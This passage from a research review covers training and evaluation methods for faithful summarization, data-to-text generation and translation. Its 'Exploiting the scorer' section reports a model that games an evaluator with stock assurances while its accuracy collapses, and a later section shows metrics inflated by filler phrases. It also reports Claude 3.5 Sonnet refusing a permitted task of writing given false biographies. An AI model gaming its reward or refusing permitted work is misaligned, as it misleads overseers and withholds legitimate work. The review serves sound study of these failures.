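| Low | Close to what the model already writes | Both fall | Repeats itself, with lower BLEU and entailment scores |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | Fluent but partly unsupported | References hold steady while rejected outputs fall | Best entailment scores |
| High | Barely related to the table | Rejected outputs fall abruptly | Much like ordinary fine-tuning |

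With little noise, the rejected outputs are so similar to the references that the model can't make them less likely without also making the references less likely. Many of the rejected outputs are probably faithful too, so the model often learns nothing about faithfulness from the pairs. With too much noise, the model can easily tell the texts apart and has little to learn. Adams and colleagues found that hard negatives worked best on average in contrastive training, but SCOPE's results show that negatives can be too hard.

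A noise level of 0.5 changes fewer than half of the words, because the source-free model often produces the same word anyway, like "of" after "in spite". The best noise level for Llama 2 7B was 0.4 on PubMed (a set of medical articles), 0.6 on E2E and 0.5 on the other datasets.

### SCOPE's results

The table compares Llama 2 7B after ordinary fine-tuning on all the data and after SCOPE. The faithfulness score is an entailment score for the first three datasets and AlignScore for the rest. SAMSum contains summaries of chat conversations.

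| Dataset | Faithfulness score | BLEU or ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| ToTTo | 46.42 → 51.88 | not available |
| WebNLG | 79.36 → 83.42 | 48.37 → 48.16 |
| E2E | 92.62 → 94.64 | 41.81 → 38.70 |
| SAMSum | 80.66 → 83.67 | 45.20 → 42.15 |
| XSum | 56.25 → 65.10 | 34.92 → 27.58 |
| PubMed | 46.89 → 58.17 | 24.58 → 24.00 |

Mistral 7B also improved on all six. Llama 2 13B improved on five, but its E2E score fell from 93.39 to 91.61.

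In the human evaluation, five annotators each compared 25 pairs of ToTTo descriptions by Llama 2 7B. They judged SCOPE's description more faithful in 50 of the 125 pairs (40.0 percent) and less faithful in 19 (15.2 percent), and the rest were ties. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but only one annotator judged each pair. The annotators were told to consider only faithfulness, so the test doesn't show whether the descriptions became less informative. It also didn't cover summaries, where ROUGE fell the most.

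The lower ROUGE scores may partly reflect the unsupported facts in XSum's references, and Duong and colleagues offer a similar explanation. In their tests of β, faithfulness rose as ROUGE fell. On XSum, lowering β from 1 to 0.1 raised AlignScore from 59.30 to 65.37 and reduced ROUGE-L from 33.80 to 30.66.

A side experiment suggests that much of the problem on XSum came from the first fine-tuning stage. When Duong and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on general instructions instead of XSum references, its summaries had an AlignScore of 84.70, and SCOPE raised this to 86.59. The same pretrained model scored 56.25 after fine-tuning on XSum, and SCOPE raised that by only about 9 points. But the general model's ROUGE-L was only 19.46, so it wrote a different kind of summary, perhaps one closer to the article's wording.

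### Small models and injected errors

Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026), in *TrueBrief*, made rejected summaries by editing correct ones. A language model replaced names and other entities with false values, then paraphrased one or more sentences and added unsupported information. They tuned four Qwen2.5 models with DPO. GPT-4o split each summary into statements and judged what share of them the source supported:

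| Parameters | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 3 billion | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 7 billion | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

DPO helped the smallest model most and did not improve on supervised fine-tuning for the two largest. The larger models had few errors left to correct, so the test may have been too easy to show a difference.

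The kind of error mattered too. The smallest model reached its score of 0.77 with false entities plus one altered sentence, but scored only 0.71 with false entities alone or with false entities plus heavy rewriting. Lakara and colleagues warn that uncontrolled edits can teach the model to recognize the style of the preferred text instead of its faithfulness. Using three rejected summaries for each preferred one also lowered the score, to 0.73 or 0.74.

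Shorter summaries tended to get higher faithfulness scores, so the researchers also had GPT-4o rate completeness on a scale from 1 to 5. The smallest model's completeness rating rose from 2.54 after supervised fine-tuning to 2.66 after DPO, so its gain in faithfulness didn't come from leaving things out.

### Preferring a corrected version of the model's own text

SCOPE and TrueBrief treat references as the preferred outputs, even if they add facts that aren't in the source. Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, avoid this by correcting the model's own summaries. The task is to turn a doctor's account of a hospital stay into instructions for the patient. The model writes a summary, a detector marks possible errors, and the model revises the marked passages. This can repeat several times. The first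 version becomes the rejected output and the revised version the preferred one.

One of their detectors, MedCat, looks up medical concepts in both texts and flags those that the source doesn't support. The other is a language model with instructions based on clinical annotation guidelines. Clinicians who didn't know which system had written each summary counted the errors of Llama 3.1 8B:

| Method | Unsupported statements | Contradictions | Total |
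|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 21 | 8 | 29 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 50 | 7 | 57 |
| Revision without a detector | 29 | 2 | 31 |
| Revision with MedCat | 24 | 1 | 25 |
| Revision with the prompted detector | 17 | 5 | 22 |
| Preference tuning | 7 | 8 | 15 |

Supervised fine-tuning nearly doubled the errors. Clinicians who write such instructions also use information that is not in the hospital account, so their texts are another example of reference divergence.

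Preference tuning produced the fewest errors in total, but all of its improvement came from removing unsupported statements. Revision with MedCat left only one contradiction, while the best tuned model, which learned from MedCat's pairs, still made eight. Learning from corrected texts evidently didn't give it the benefit of checking a draft against the source. Clinicians' relevance ratings rose from 3.23 to 3.90 out of 5, so there is no sign that it left out what mattered. The counts are small, and results for other models varied. By one clinician's count, errors fell from 26 to 13 for Llama 3.2 3B, but only from 15 to 13 for Gemma 3 4B.

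### Rare hallucinations in translation

Good translation models rarely produce translations unrelated to the source, so collecting examples takes a lot of text. For *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization*, Tang, Chatterjee and Garg (2025) had ALMA-7B-R, a translation model built on Llama 2, translate 2 to 10 million English news sentences into each of five languages. They used an automatic measure of similarity in meaning to flag hallucinations. For each one, the model generated 40 alternatives, and they used a second measure to pick the best. This produced about 16,600 pairs of a hallucination and a better translation.

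Their loss leaves out the frozen copy and adds the usual maximum likelihood term for the preferred translation:

$$L=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p(y^+\mid x)}{p(y^-\mid x)}\right)-\log p(y^+\mid x)$$

Training reduced the average hallucination rate on new sentences from 0.127 to 0.005 percent. It also slightly lowered general translation quality, but adding preference data about ordinary translation errors recovered most of that loss.

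They also tested the two terms separately. The table shows the number of hallucinations in roughly half a million sentences per language:

| Training | Czech | German | Icelandic | Russian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 202 | 47 | 384 | 186 | 2,178 |
| Preference term only | 10 | 5 | 72 | 83,836 | 174 |
| Likelihood term only | 216 | 124 | 441 | 127 | 931 |
| Both | 7 | 1 | 37 | 2 | 73 |

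With the preference term alone, the average rate rose to 3.556 percent, nearly all of it from Russian. The term worked well by itself in the other four languages. The Russian failure would make sense if both translations had become less probable and other text had taken their place. The likelihood term counteracts this by keeping the preferred translation probable.

The same measure that selected the rejected translations also scored the results, which may exaggerate the improvement. At a less strict threshold, the hallucination rate fell from 1.067 to 0.271 percent, a reduction of 75 percent instead of 96. A separate detector for repeated phrases also found fewer hallucinations. That check is relevant because 58 to 86 percent of the original hallucinations, depending on the language, were repetitions.

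### Making the preference depend on the source

In all these methods, a given text is either always preferred or always rejected, so a model can learn to favor certain texts without consulting the source. He et al. avoided this in a task where models had to express a list of claims and nothing else. They started with a text and its list of claims, dropped some of the claims, and had a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B write a new text from the shorter list. The original text is preferred when the full list is the source, because the new text omits claims, but rejected in favor of the new text when the shorter list is the source, because it then contains unsupported claims.

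A sentence that mentions antibiotics would be right for the full patient table but wrong for a version without the treatment. The researchers used each pair in only one direction, chosen so that the preferred text would still answer the request, but the training set contained both kinds of case.

They used F1, which penalizes both omissions and additions, to score six tasks that required the output to include every claim. For two other tasks, which allowed omissions, they used precision, the share of the output's claims that the source supports. An output counts as flawless if it has none of the errors that its task's score penalizes.

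| Llama 3.1 8B | F1, all claims required | Flawless | Precision, omissions allowed | Flawless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 69.1% | 3.7% | 73.6% | 36.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 81.9% | 11.7% | 87.6% | 57.8% |
| With DPO | 91.0% | 28.0% | 93.3% | 52.9% |

Preference tuning improved every score except the share of texts with no errors. That share can fall even as precision rises if the texts get longer, because each extra claim is another chance of an error. This may have happened on XSum, where the tuned model had trouble keeping to a limit of about 25 words.

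A model could get a perfect score by copying out the list of claims. To check for this, He and colleagues had a judge model rate how well each text followed its instructions, from 1 to 5. Joining the claims together scored 2.01. The original Llama scored 3.75 and the tuned version 3.92, so the tuned model wasn't just copying.

One task supplied false biographies, such as one that made Oscar Wilde a discoverer of quantum mechanics, and required models to include all the false claims. F1 rose from 23.7 percent for the original Llama to 81.0 percent after both training stages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.0 percent because it usually refused to write something untrue.

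### Rewarding faithful outputs

Reinforcement learning doesn't need pairs. The model writes outputs y for a source x, a scorer assigns each a reward r, and training maximizes the average reward:

$$J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right]$$

Minimum risk training, an early form of this, used word overlap instead of a faithfulness score. A common current method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), generates several outputs for the same source and compares each output's reward with the group's average. If three descriptions of the patient score 1 and a fourth, which mentions amoxicillin, scores 0, the average is 0.75. Training makes the first three more probable, with a weight of 0.25 each, and the fourth less probable, with a weight of 0.75. The original version of GRPO also divides these differences by their standard deviation. If all the outputs get the same reward,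 the model learns nothing from them.

In 2023, Paul Roit and colleagues trained summarizers using an entailment score as the reward. With this reward, the model gains nothing by imitating reference summaries that add facts missing from the source. It also gains nothing by covering more of the source, which may be why Eisenstein and colleagues' summaries became shorter.

### Correct answers from unfaithful reasoning

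Most reinforcement learning for reasoning rewards the final answer, which can be right even if the steps before it are not. In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) studied questions that come with all the passages needed to answer them. They call a step faithful if the passages state it or it follows logically from them. In their human-annotated test set, 49.5 percent of the solutions with at least one unfaithful step still reached the correct answer. The set consists of cases on which automatic judges disagreed, so the share may differ in ordinary use.

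They then trained three Qwen3 models with GRPO, first with a reward for the answer alone and then with an added reward for each step. The step reward came from a model trained on 29,612 automatically labeled steps. Each cell gives the average faithfulness of the steps according to Qwen3.5-27B, then according to Gemma 4 31B:

| Parameters | Before training | Answer reward | Answer and step rewards |
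|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 67.7 / 68.2 | 63.6 / 64.8 | 74.6 / 74.1 |
| 4 billion | 77.3 / 74.3 | 77.7 / 75.6 | 78.7 / 76.2 |
| 8 billion | 78.3 / 78.4 | 76.1 / 77.5 | 79.1 / 79.8 |

With the answer reward alone, the smallest model's score on questions that combine facts from several passages rose from 17.7 to 39.1, but its reasoning became less faithful. Faithfulness fell less in the largest model and rose slightly in the middle one. The step reward raised faithfulness at every size and also improved the answers.

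The two judges agree on these trends, but they aren't fully independent of the reward, because Qwen3.5-27B helped label the reward model's training data, as did another Gemma 4 model. Pham and colleagues report no human ratings of the trained models' reasoning.

### Answering too much or too little

A reward for correct answers also encourages guessing when the source doesn't contain the answer. Zhang, Peng and colleagues tested this in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) with PFaithBench, which presents each question twice, once with a passage that contains the answer and once with a version that lacks the key information. A faithful model should answer in the first case and respond "I don't know" in the second.

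Of 39 models, 35 made clearly more errors by answering without evidence (over-answering) than by declining despite having it (over-abstention). Qwen3.6-27B answered 28 percent of the unanswerable questions when responding directly and 57 percent when reasoning first, but reasoning lowered Qwen3.5-9B's rate from 32 to 17 percent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on answer rewards may be partly responsible for over-answering, because these rewards often count a justified "I don't know" as a wrong answer.

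They used GRPO with a reward that penalizes both errors:

| Response | Sufficient passage | Insufficient passage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | +1 | −1 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | −1 |
| "I don't know" | −1 | +1 |

Suppose a model assigns probability s to the passage being sufficient, and would answer correctly with probability c if it is. Answering has an expected reward of sc − (1 − s), and declining has an expected reward of 1 − 2s, so answering is better when s > 2/(3 + c). With c = 0.8, the model should answer when s is above about 0.53, slightly better than even odds. If the reward were 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, declining would never have a higher expected reward than answering.

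The choice of training data mattered as much as the reward. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on multi-hop questions, which need several facts, and on single-hop questions, which need one. In two of the tests, all the answerable examples came from one type and all the unanswerable ones from the other. Each cell gives the rate of over-answering, then of over-abstention:

| Training data | Multi-hop test | Single-hop test |
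|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6% / 6.5% | 45.4% / 6.0% |
| Answerable multi-hop, unanswerable single-hop | 63.4% / 2.6% | 1.4% / 61.7% |
| Answerable single-hop, unanswerable multi-hop | 3.3% / 95.6% | 83.2% / 1.1% |
| Both versions of each question | 18.1% / 10.6% | 13.7% / 7.7% |

With the mismatched data, the model seems to have learned which type of question to answer rather than how to check the passage. Including both versions of each question removes this shortcut, much as reversing the preference does in He and colleagues' method. A higher share of answerable examples led to more over-answering, and a higher share of unanswerable ones led to more over-abstention. The same procedure produced the training and test questions, so the improvement may be smaller on other material.

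### Exploiting the scorer

Unlike reranking, reinforcement learning changes the generator, so if the reward overrates a kind of output, training can make that kind more and more common. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) shows how this happens on GSM8K, a set of math problems. The reward was the log probability that an evaluator model, without access to the true answer, would answer "Yes" when asked whether a solution was correct.

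At first this worked about as well as checking against the true answers. Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from about 30 to over 90 percent. With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. By then the solutions were full of assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Averaging the judgments of four evaluator models didn't prevent the collapse, because the generator found phrases that most of them accepted.

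Giving the evaluator the true answer for 10 percent of the problems kept accuracy stable, and 1 percent prevented most of the decline. The equivalent for faithfulness would be a small set of human-annotated outputs. That is harder to arrange because the model keeps producing new outputs that nobody has annotated, whereas the answer to a mathematics problem stays the same.

### What training on new outputs adds

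None of these studies trains the same model for faithfulness both on fixed pairs and by reinforcement learning, so the case for training on new outputs rests on how the methods work. Training on new outputs has its clearest advantage in addressing exposure bias. TrueBrief's rejected summaries don't contain the model's own mistakes, and neither do the edited negatives in contrastive training. Pairs made from the model's own outputs do, but only mistakes it made before tuning began. Even with these pairs, the preference loss lowers the probability of whatever followed a mistake without training the model to recover from it.

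Reinforcement learning favors returning to the source after a mistake, provided some outputs do this and score higher than those that don't. A reward based on the share of supported claims can create this difference in scores, as can a reward for each step. An all-or-nothing reward can't, because a text with one unsupported claim scores no better than a text with ten.

Reinforcement learning can also avoid reference divergence, because an entailment reward judges outputs against the source and doesn't use references. In the treatment example, such a reward would penalize an added duration. This advantage doesn't depend on generating new outputs during training. The fixed pairs of Seethakantha and colleagues have it too, because the model wrote both texts in each pair and the detector compares them with the hospital account.

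## Whether the gains survive stricter tests

Most of the gains reported for these fixes come from the papers that proposed them, which usually compare the method with an ordinary version of the same model and score both automatically. A higher score may mean that the model makes fewer mistakes, but it could also mean that the model copies more of its source, that the ordinary version was easy to beat, or that the measure overrates the method's output.

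### Faithfulness gained by copying

A summary that copies a sentence from the article word for word is almost always faithful. Suppose a model copies half of its headlines and writes the other half in its own words. If 95 percent of the copied headlines and 75 percent of the reworded ones are faithful, the overall rate is 85 percent. A method that makes the model copy 80 percent of its headlines raises the rate to 91 percent without making the model any better at rewording.

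In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) tested how faithful a summarizer becomes when it learns to copy more. They measured copying by coverage, the percentage of a summary's words that occur in the source. Their datasets were Gigaword, where the model writes a headline from an article's first sentence, and WikiHow, where it condenses a paragraph of instructions into one sentence. They sorted the training examples into four groups by the coverage of the reference summary and fine-tuned a BART model on each group. Nothing in this training targets faithfulness, so comparing the four models shows the effect of copying more. Three annotators judged each model's summaries of 200 articles.

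On Gigaword, the model with the lowest coverage (50.3 percent) was faithful 71.8 percent of the time, and the one with the highest (86.9 percent) 89.2 percent. The four points form a control curve C. A method's effective faithfulness is its distance above or below the curve at its own coverage c:

$$\text{effective faithfulness} = F - C(c)$$

where F is the percentage of faithful summaries.

Ladhak and colleagues tested two published methods against the curve. Loss truncation skips the training references with the highest loss. The other method trains only on the words that DAE, the checker of grammatical relations, accepts. They also tested a selector of their own. The curve values below come from straight lines between the four control models:

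| System | Gigaword: coverage | Faithful | Curve | WikiHow: coverage | Faithful | Curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.1 | 83.3 | 87.1 | 82.8 | 86.9 | 88.2 |
| Loss truncation | 79.6 | 87.2 | 87.8 | 84.9 | 87.8 | 88.7 |
| Training on words DAE accepts | 78.2 | 86.3 | 87.5 | 84.2 | 88.8 | 88.5 |
| Selector | 64.6 | 84.2 | 81.7 | 78.7 | 87.8 | 86.7 |

(One of the paper's tables seems to list the two WikiHow columns in the wrong order. The curve values assume so, which fits the paper's other results.)

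Both published methods beat ordinary training on both datasets. But loss truncation is below the curve on both, and the DAE method is above it only on WikiHow. Ladhak and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement came from copying.

The Gigaword figures support a weaker conclusion. Between the coverage of ordinary training and that of loss truncation, the curve rises by only 0.6 points, while faithfulness rose by 3.8. The ordinary model started well below the curve, so most of the gain came from catching up with it. That model was also trained on the low-coverage references, which probably contain more unsupported facts. The high-coverage control models were not trained on those references, so they benefited from crude data filtering as well as from copying. A method that fails to beat them may still have helped, but no more than this filtering would have.

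The selector generates a summary with each of the four control models and picks the one with the lowest coverage among those that a FactCC classifier accepts. On Gigaword, its summaries were slightly more faithful than those from ordinary training, and their coverage was 11.5 points lower. The selector had an advantage over the other methods because its classifier was trained on the annotators' judgments. With only 200 articles per system, gaps of one or two points could easily be chance, and even the selector's 2.5-point lead over the Gigaword curve is uncertain. A better selector could still improve on these results, since choosing by the annotators' own verdicts gave summaries that were 98.0 percent faithful at a coverage of 63.6.

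Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, found the same trade-off without changing the training data. During beam search, they multiplied a summary's probability by a discount for each copied stretch f:

$$\lambda_h(|f|) = 2^{-|f|^2/h^2}$$

With h = 4, the discount on copying halves the probability when four words in a row are copied and divides it by 16 when eight are. Crowd workers judged one random sentence from each of 10,200 summaries by BART models. On CNN/DailyMail, 91.2 percent of the sentences were faithful with no discount, 87.0 percent with h = 4, and 76.7 percent with the stronger discount of h = 2. A reward for copying raised the share to 94.8 percent. The discount also forces the model away from its most probable wording, which may itself cause some errors.

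Copying doesn't explain every difference between systems. Dreyer and colleagues also compared models at the same level of abstractiveness, 50 percent on their scale. The model trained on CNN/DailyMail was faithful 84.4 percent of the time, compared with 68.9 percent for one trained on Multi-News, whose summaries each cover several articles.

Whether copying is a fault depends on the reader. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, had people rate cited answers that ranged from direct quotations to free rewording. Raters found reworded answers up to 200 percent more useful. But rewording cut the share of properly cited sentences by up to half, and people took up to three times as long to check the citations.

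*Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization* (2026) reports that selecting among generated candidates raised the AlignScore of BART's two-sentence CNN/DailyMail summaries from 91.85 to 94.99. ROUGE-L fell from 37.19 to 32.65, and the summaries grew from 36 to 45 words. As with some earlier results, these figures alone don't show whether the summaries became more accurate or just copied longer sentences.

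### Five methods on the same models

Duong and colleagues compared SCOPE, their preference tuning method, with four earlier methods on Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B. Three of these change only the decoding. Context-aware decoding subtracts the prediction the model makes without the source, mutual-information decoding does so only when the model is uncertain, and critic-driven decoding uses a classifier. The fourth, CLIFF, uses contrastive training. The researchers gave every method the same number of annotated examples and tuned each method separately for each dataset.

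The table gives the results for Llama 2 7B. It reports an entailment score for the first four datasets, which involve structured data, and AlignScore for the last three, which are summarization datasets.

| Method | ToTTo | E2E | FeTaQA | WebNLG | SAMSum | XSum | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning alone | 46.42 | 92.62 | 39.06 | 79.36 | 80.66 | 56.25 | 46.89 |
| Context-aware decoding | 46.33 | 92.74 | 39.67 | 79.62 | 81.65 | 57.58 | 52.68 |
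| Mutual-information decoding | 46.36 | 92.66 | 39.23 | 79.54 | 81.03 | 56.29 | 48.03 |
| Critic-driven decoding | 46.22 | 92.70 | 39.10 | 79.47 | 81.52 | 55.80 | 48.02 |
| CLIFF | 46.69 | 92.64 | 39.67 | 79.92 | 81.30 | 57.46 | 45.64 |
| SCOPE | 51.88 | 94.64 | 42.97 | 83.42 | 83.67 | 65.10 | 58.17 |

On ToTTo, the earlier methods all scored within 0.3 points of fine-tuning alone. For the decoding methods, this is partly because the weights chosen by validation score were too small to have much effect. Context-aware decoding originally used a weight of 0.5 for summaries, but the best weight on ToTTo was 0.01. In the earlier two-word example, a weight of 0.5 raises the probability of the supported word from 0.45 to 0.76, while a weight of 0.01 raises it only to 0.457. Critic-driven decoding had a weight of 0.01 on WebNLG, compared with 0.25 in the original experiments. The near-ties therefore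 show only that strong corrections didn't improve the validation score, not that they had no effect.

GPT-4 also compared each method's outputs with those of fine-tuning alone. On ToTTo, it judged 93.1 percent of context-aware decoding's comparisons to be ties, while SCOPE won 35.0 percent of its comparisons and lost 17.7 percent. On PubMed, where the best weight was 0.40, context-aware decoding won 53.8 percent and lost 34.3 percent, while SCOPE won 74.5 percent and lost 2.8 percent.

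SCOPE had the highest score in every column of the table, but on E2E the 13B model did worse with SCOPE than with fine-tuning alone. SCOPE also lowered ROUGE-L on XSum by 7.3 points for Llama 2 7B and 11.6 for Mistral. Mistral's gains on E2E, FeTaQA and WebNLG were not statistically significant.

The comparison also has no control for copying, and Duong and colleagues note that SCOPE tends to quote the article on XSum. For an article about Lee Johnson, a football manager whose team kept losing, the fine-tuned model's summary mentioned a 2–0 defeat, although the article didn't give the score. SCOPE's summary had no invented score, but it put three separate words from Johnson's interview in quotation marks. The first summary scored 4.0 on AlignScore and the second scored 86.5. SCOPE removed an error in this case, but without a control curve we can't tell how much of its 8.9-point gain on XSum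 came from quoting.

The choice of baseline can matter more than the choice of method. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, measured how AlignScore on XSum depends on the decoding rule alone:

| Model | Random sampling | Greedy | Beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 19.2 | 58.9 | 61.9 |
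| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.3 | 83.6 | 86.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled into Qwen 7B | 60.2 | 80.5 | 82.5 |

A new method that uses beam search could look excellent compared with a baseline that uses sampling. Llama 3.2 3B, without fine-tuning on XSum, also scored far above the 65.10 that SCOPE reached with the larger Llama 2 7B. If faithfulness is the only goal, skipping the noisy references may work better than fine-tuning on them and then correcting the errors that result.

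Duong and colleagues developed SCOPE but none of the four earlier methods, so their comparison is an independent test of only those four. Even that test is imperfect because they had to rebuild CLIFF for decoder-only models. Other groups have also seen gains from preference tuning with different kinds of pairs, which supports the general approach. But in the TrueBrief experiments, preference tuning added nothing to supervised fine-tuning for the two largest Qwen2.5 models. Llama 2 and Mistral 7B both date from 2023, and stronger models may make fewer errors for SCOPE to correct.

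### Summaries and descriptions of data

The table gives each method's average change from fine-tuning alone across all three models, calculated from the paper's results. It shows which methods carried over from one task to the other. The two columns use different scores, so values can be compared only within a column.

| Method | Structured data (entailment score) | Summaries (AlignScore) |
|---|---|---|
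| Context-aware decoding | +0.3 | +1.8 |
| Mutual-information decoding | +0.1 | +0.6 |
| Critic-driven decoding | 0.0 | +0.7 |
| CLIFF | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| SCOPE | +3.3 | +7.1 |

Only SCOPE made a clear difference on structured data. In summarization, context-aware decoding helped mainly on PubMed, where it added 5.8 points for Llama 2 7B, 5.3 for Llama 2 13B and 1.8 for Mistral.

Duong and colleagues suggest that most of the earlier methods suit small encoder-decoder models, and that several target summarization, which needs less adaptation than describing data. The second reason doesn't apply to critic-driven decoding, because its inventors designed it for data-to-text generation. They reported gains on WebNLG with BART, but the method added only 0.1 points on WebNLG with Llama 2 7B.

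The scores may explain part of the difference. For structured data, the entailment score is the lowest of several probabilities, one for whether the table supports the text and the others for whether the text expresses each fact in the table. A single omission can therefore lower the score as much as an invented fact can. A decoding rule that discounts unsupported words does little to prevent omissions and could cause some. SCOPE's descriptions seem more complete. On ToTTo, PARENT recall, which measures how much of the table the text covers, rose from 80.55 to 86.11. In one WebNLG example about a Mexican city, the fine-tuned model left out the form of government and SCOPE included it. AlignScore doesn't penalize omissions, so summarization methods can raise it just by avoiding additions.

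The best weights may also have been so small on structured data because a sentence about a table consists largely of values joined by predictable phrases. Subtracting a source-free prediction penalizes those phrases most, as in the earlier example where a high weight turned "was diagnosed with pneumonia" into "was diagnosed pneumonia". The researchers didn't test this explanation.

### Tuning and judging on related measures

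Duong and colleagues chose each method's settings using the same entailment score or AlignScore that they used to compare the results. Using separate data for tuning and testing prevents a lucky result on one set of examples from deciding the outcome, but it doesn't correct a flaw in the measure, because the flaw affects both sets.

Suppose a measure gives 5 extra points to summaries that copy heavily. A setting whose summaries are 60 percent faithful and copy little scores 60, while one whose summaries are 58 percent faithful but copy heavily scores 63. Tuning picks the second setting, and the test then shows a 3-point gain although faithfulness fell by 2. A different measure would reveal the mistake only if it didn't also favor copying. Ladhak and colleagues found that scores from an entailment model, FactCC and DAE all tended to rise with coverage, a measure of copying.

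The researchers tuned all five methods the same way, so this problem affects the ranking less than the size of the gains. SCOPE also did better on measures they hadn't used for tuning. On XSum, for example, Llama 2 7B's FactCC score rose from 74.63 to 89.05 and its QuestEval score from 31.99 to 38.76. But FactCC may reward SCOPE's quoting, as AlignScore does. The small human comparison on ToTTo is the best evidence that SCOPE's gain is real, because it doesn't depend on an automatic measure.

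Ye and colleagues kept their training measures more separate from their test measures. They labeled preference pairs with two quick-to-compute measures, based on sentence similarity and entailment, and discarded pairs on which the two disagreed. They then tested the models with AlignScore and FactCC, and report consistent gains on models from BART to the distilled DeepSeek-R1. The two summaries in each pair had similar wording, so the models had less opportunity to learn a style instead of accuracy. The training and test measures are only partly separate, because one of the training measures and both test measures rely on similar entailment techniques.

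*Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (Ramprasad and Wallace, 2024) showed that some of these measures are easily inflated. Adding a content-free phrase such as "the document discusses" to summaries raised the scores of SummaC, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck by 0.10 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, about as much as correcting a factual error. The increase was often larger than the difference between summaries from small and large models. In one case, adding a sentence that merely said the summary followed from the document raised the AlignScore from 0.33 to 0.76.

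Adding a random sentence from the source to an incorrect summary also raised most scores, often by as much as correcting the error did. Suppose a measure averages over sentences. If the wrong sentence scores 0.2 and the copied one scores 1, the summary's score rises from 0.2 to 0.6, although the error is still there.

One of SCOPE's own examples has a questionable score. For an article about the footballer Fischer moving to Middlesbrough, the fine-tuned model's summary had the wrong player. SCOPE's summary had the right surname but added the first name "Nicky" and an undisclosed fee, neither of which was in the article. It still received an AlignScore of 82.65.

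GPT-4o-mini, a language model used as a judge, was more robust in Ramprasad and Wallace's tests. The added phrases barely affected its verdicts, but its own knowledge influenced them. With ordinary articles as sources, it preferred an unsupported summary to a supported one in only 0.2 percent of cases. That rose to 3.1 percent when Ramprasad and Wallace altered the articles to contradict well-known facts, so that the unsupported summary was the true one.

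### How well detectors agree with people

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on 750 summaries by ten language models. Annotators, most of them specialists in the field, marked the hallucinations. The paper reports balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's accuracy on summaries with hallucinations and its accuracy on summaries without them. A detector that accepts every summary scores 50 percent.

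| Detector | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| RAGAS with GPT-4o, which checks claims separately | 62.3% |
| o1-mini | 61.2% |
| o3-mini | 58.9% |
| GPT-4o | 56.2% |
| MiniCheck, best version | 55.2% |
| AlignScore, large version | 52.0% |

Bao and colleagues deliberately chose articles with many summaries on which five popular detectors disagreed, so these figures are not error rates for ordinary summaries. This selection pushes the scores of those five, which include GPT-4o, toward chance. AlignScore and MiniCheck weren't among them, so their low scores are more informative. For nine of the 13 detectors, over 70 percent of mistakes were failures to catch clear, unwanted hallucinations. Two methods with similar AlignScores could therefore differ a great deal in the subtle errors they make.

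Results also depend on what counts as a hallucination. Bao and colleagues called an addition benign if it was true or sensible and a reader would accept it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had unwanted hallucinations in 48.0 percent of these difficult summaries. Counting questionable and benign ones as well raised its rate to 82.7 percent and lowered its rank from joint third to seventh.

Human annotators make mistakes too. In the first round of annotation for FaithBench, agreement between annotators was sometimes no better than chance, though it rose substantially after they discussed their disagreements. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) examined four older benchmarks in which people gave each summary a single label. By the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful. The researchers had five language models score every sentence, then tested whether the human labels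 correlated better with the worst sentence's score or the average score. On two benchmarks, the average correlated better for all five models. For Qwen3-32B on the largest benchmark, the correlations were 0.47 with the average and 0.39 with the worst sentence. Results on the other two benchmarks were mixed.

On one benchmark, all five models flagged at least one sentence in 40 percent of the summaries that people had labeled faithful. The researchers checked 28 of these sentences and found that 22 were unsupported. On the other benchmarks, the models flagged between 2 and 14 percent of such summaries. A detector can therefore agree well with human labels by missing the same isolated errors that people miss.

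Results are similar for descriptions of data. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) asked six language models, and crowd workers who had passed a qualifying test, to mark errors in weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports. The best models agreed with the workers about as well as the workers agreed with one another, though that agreement was only moderate. Annotating 1,000 texts cost $3.60 with o3-mini and about $500 with crowd workers.

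The researchers then checked samples by hand and accepted 49.5 percent of the models' annotations, though that sample also included a propaganda-detection task. Of 108 human annotations of the data descriptions, they accepted 49 and found 17 more that marked a real problem but put it in the wrong category. Even when a model's annotation was correct, people had marked only about half of the text it covered.
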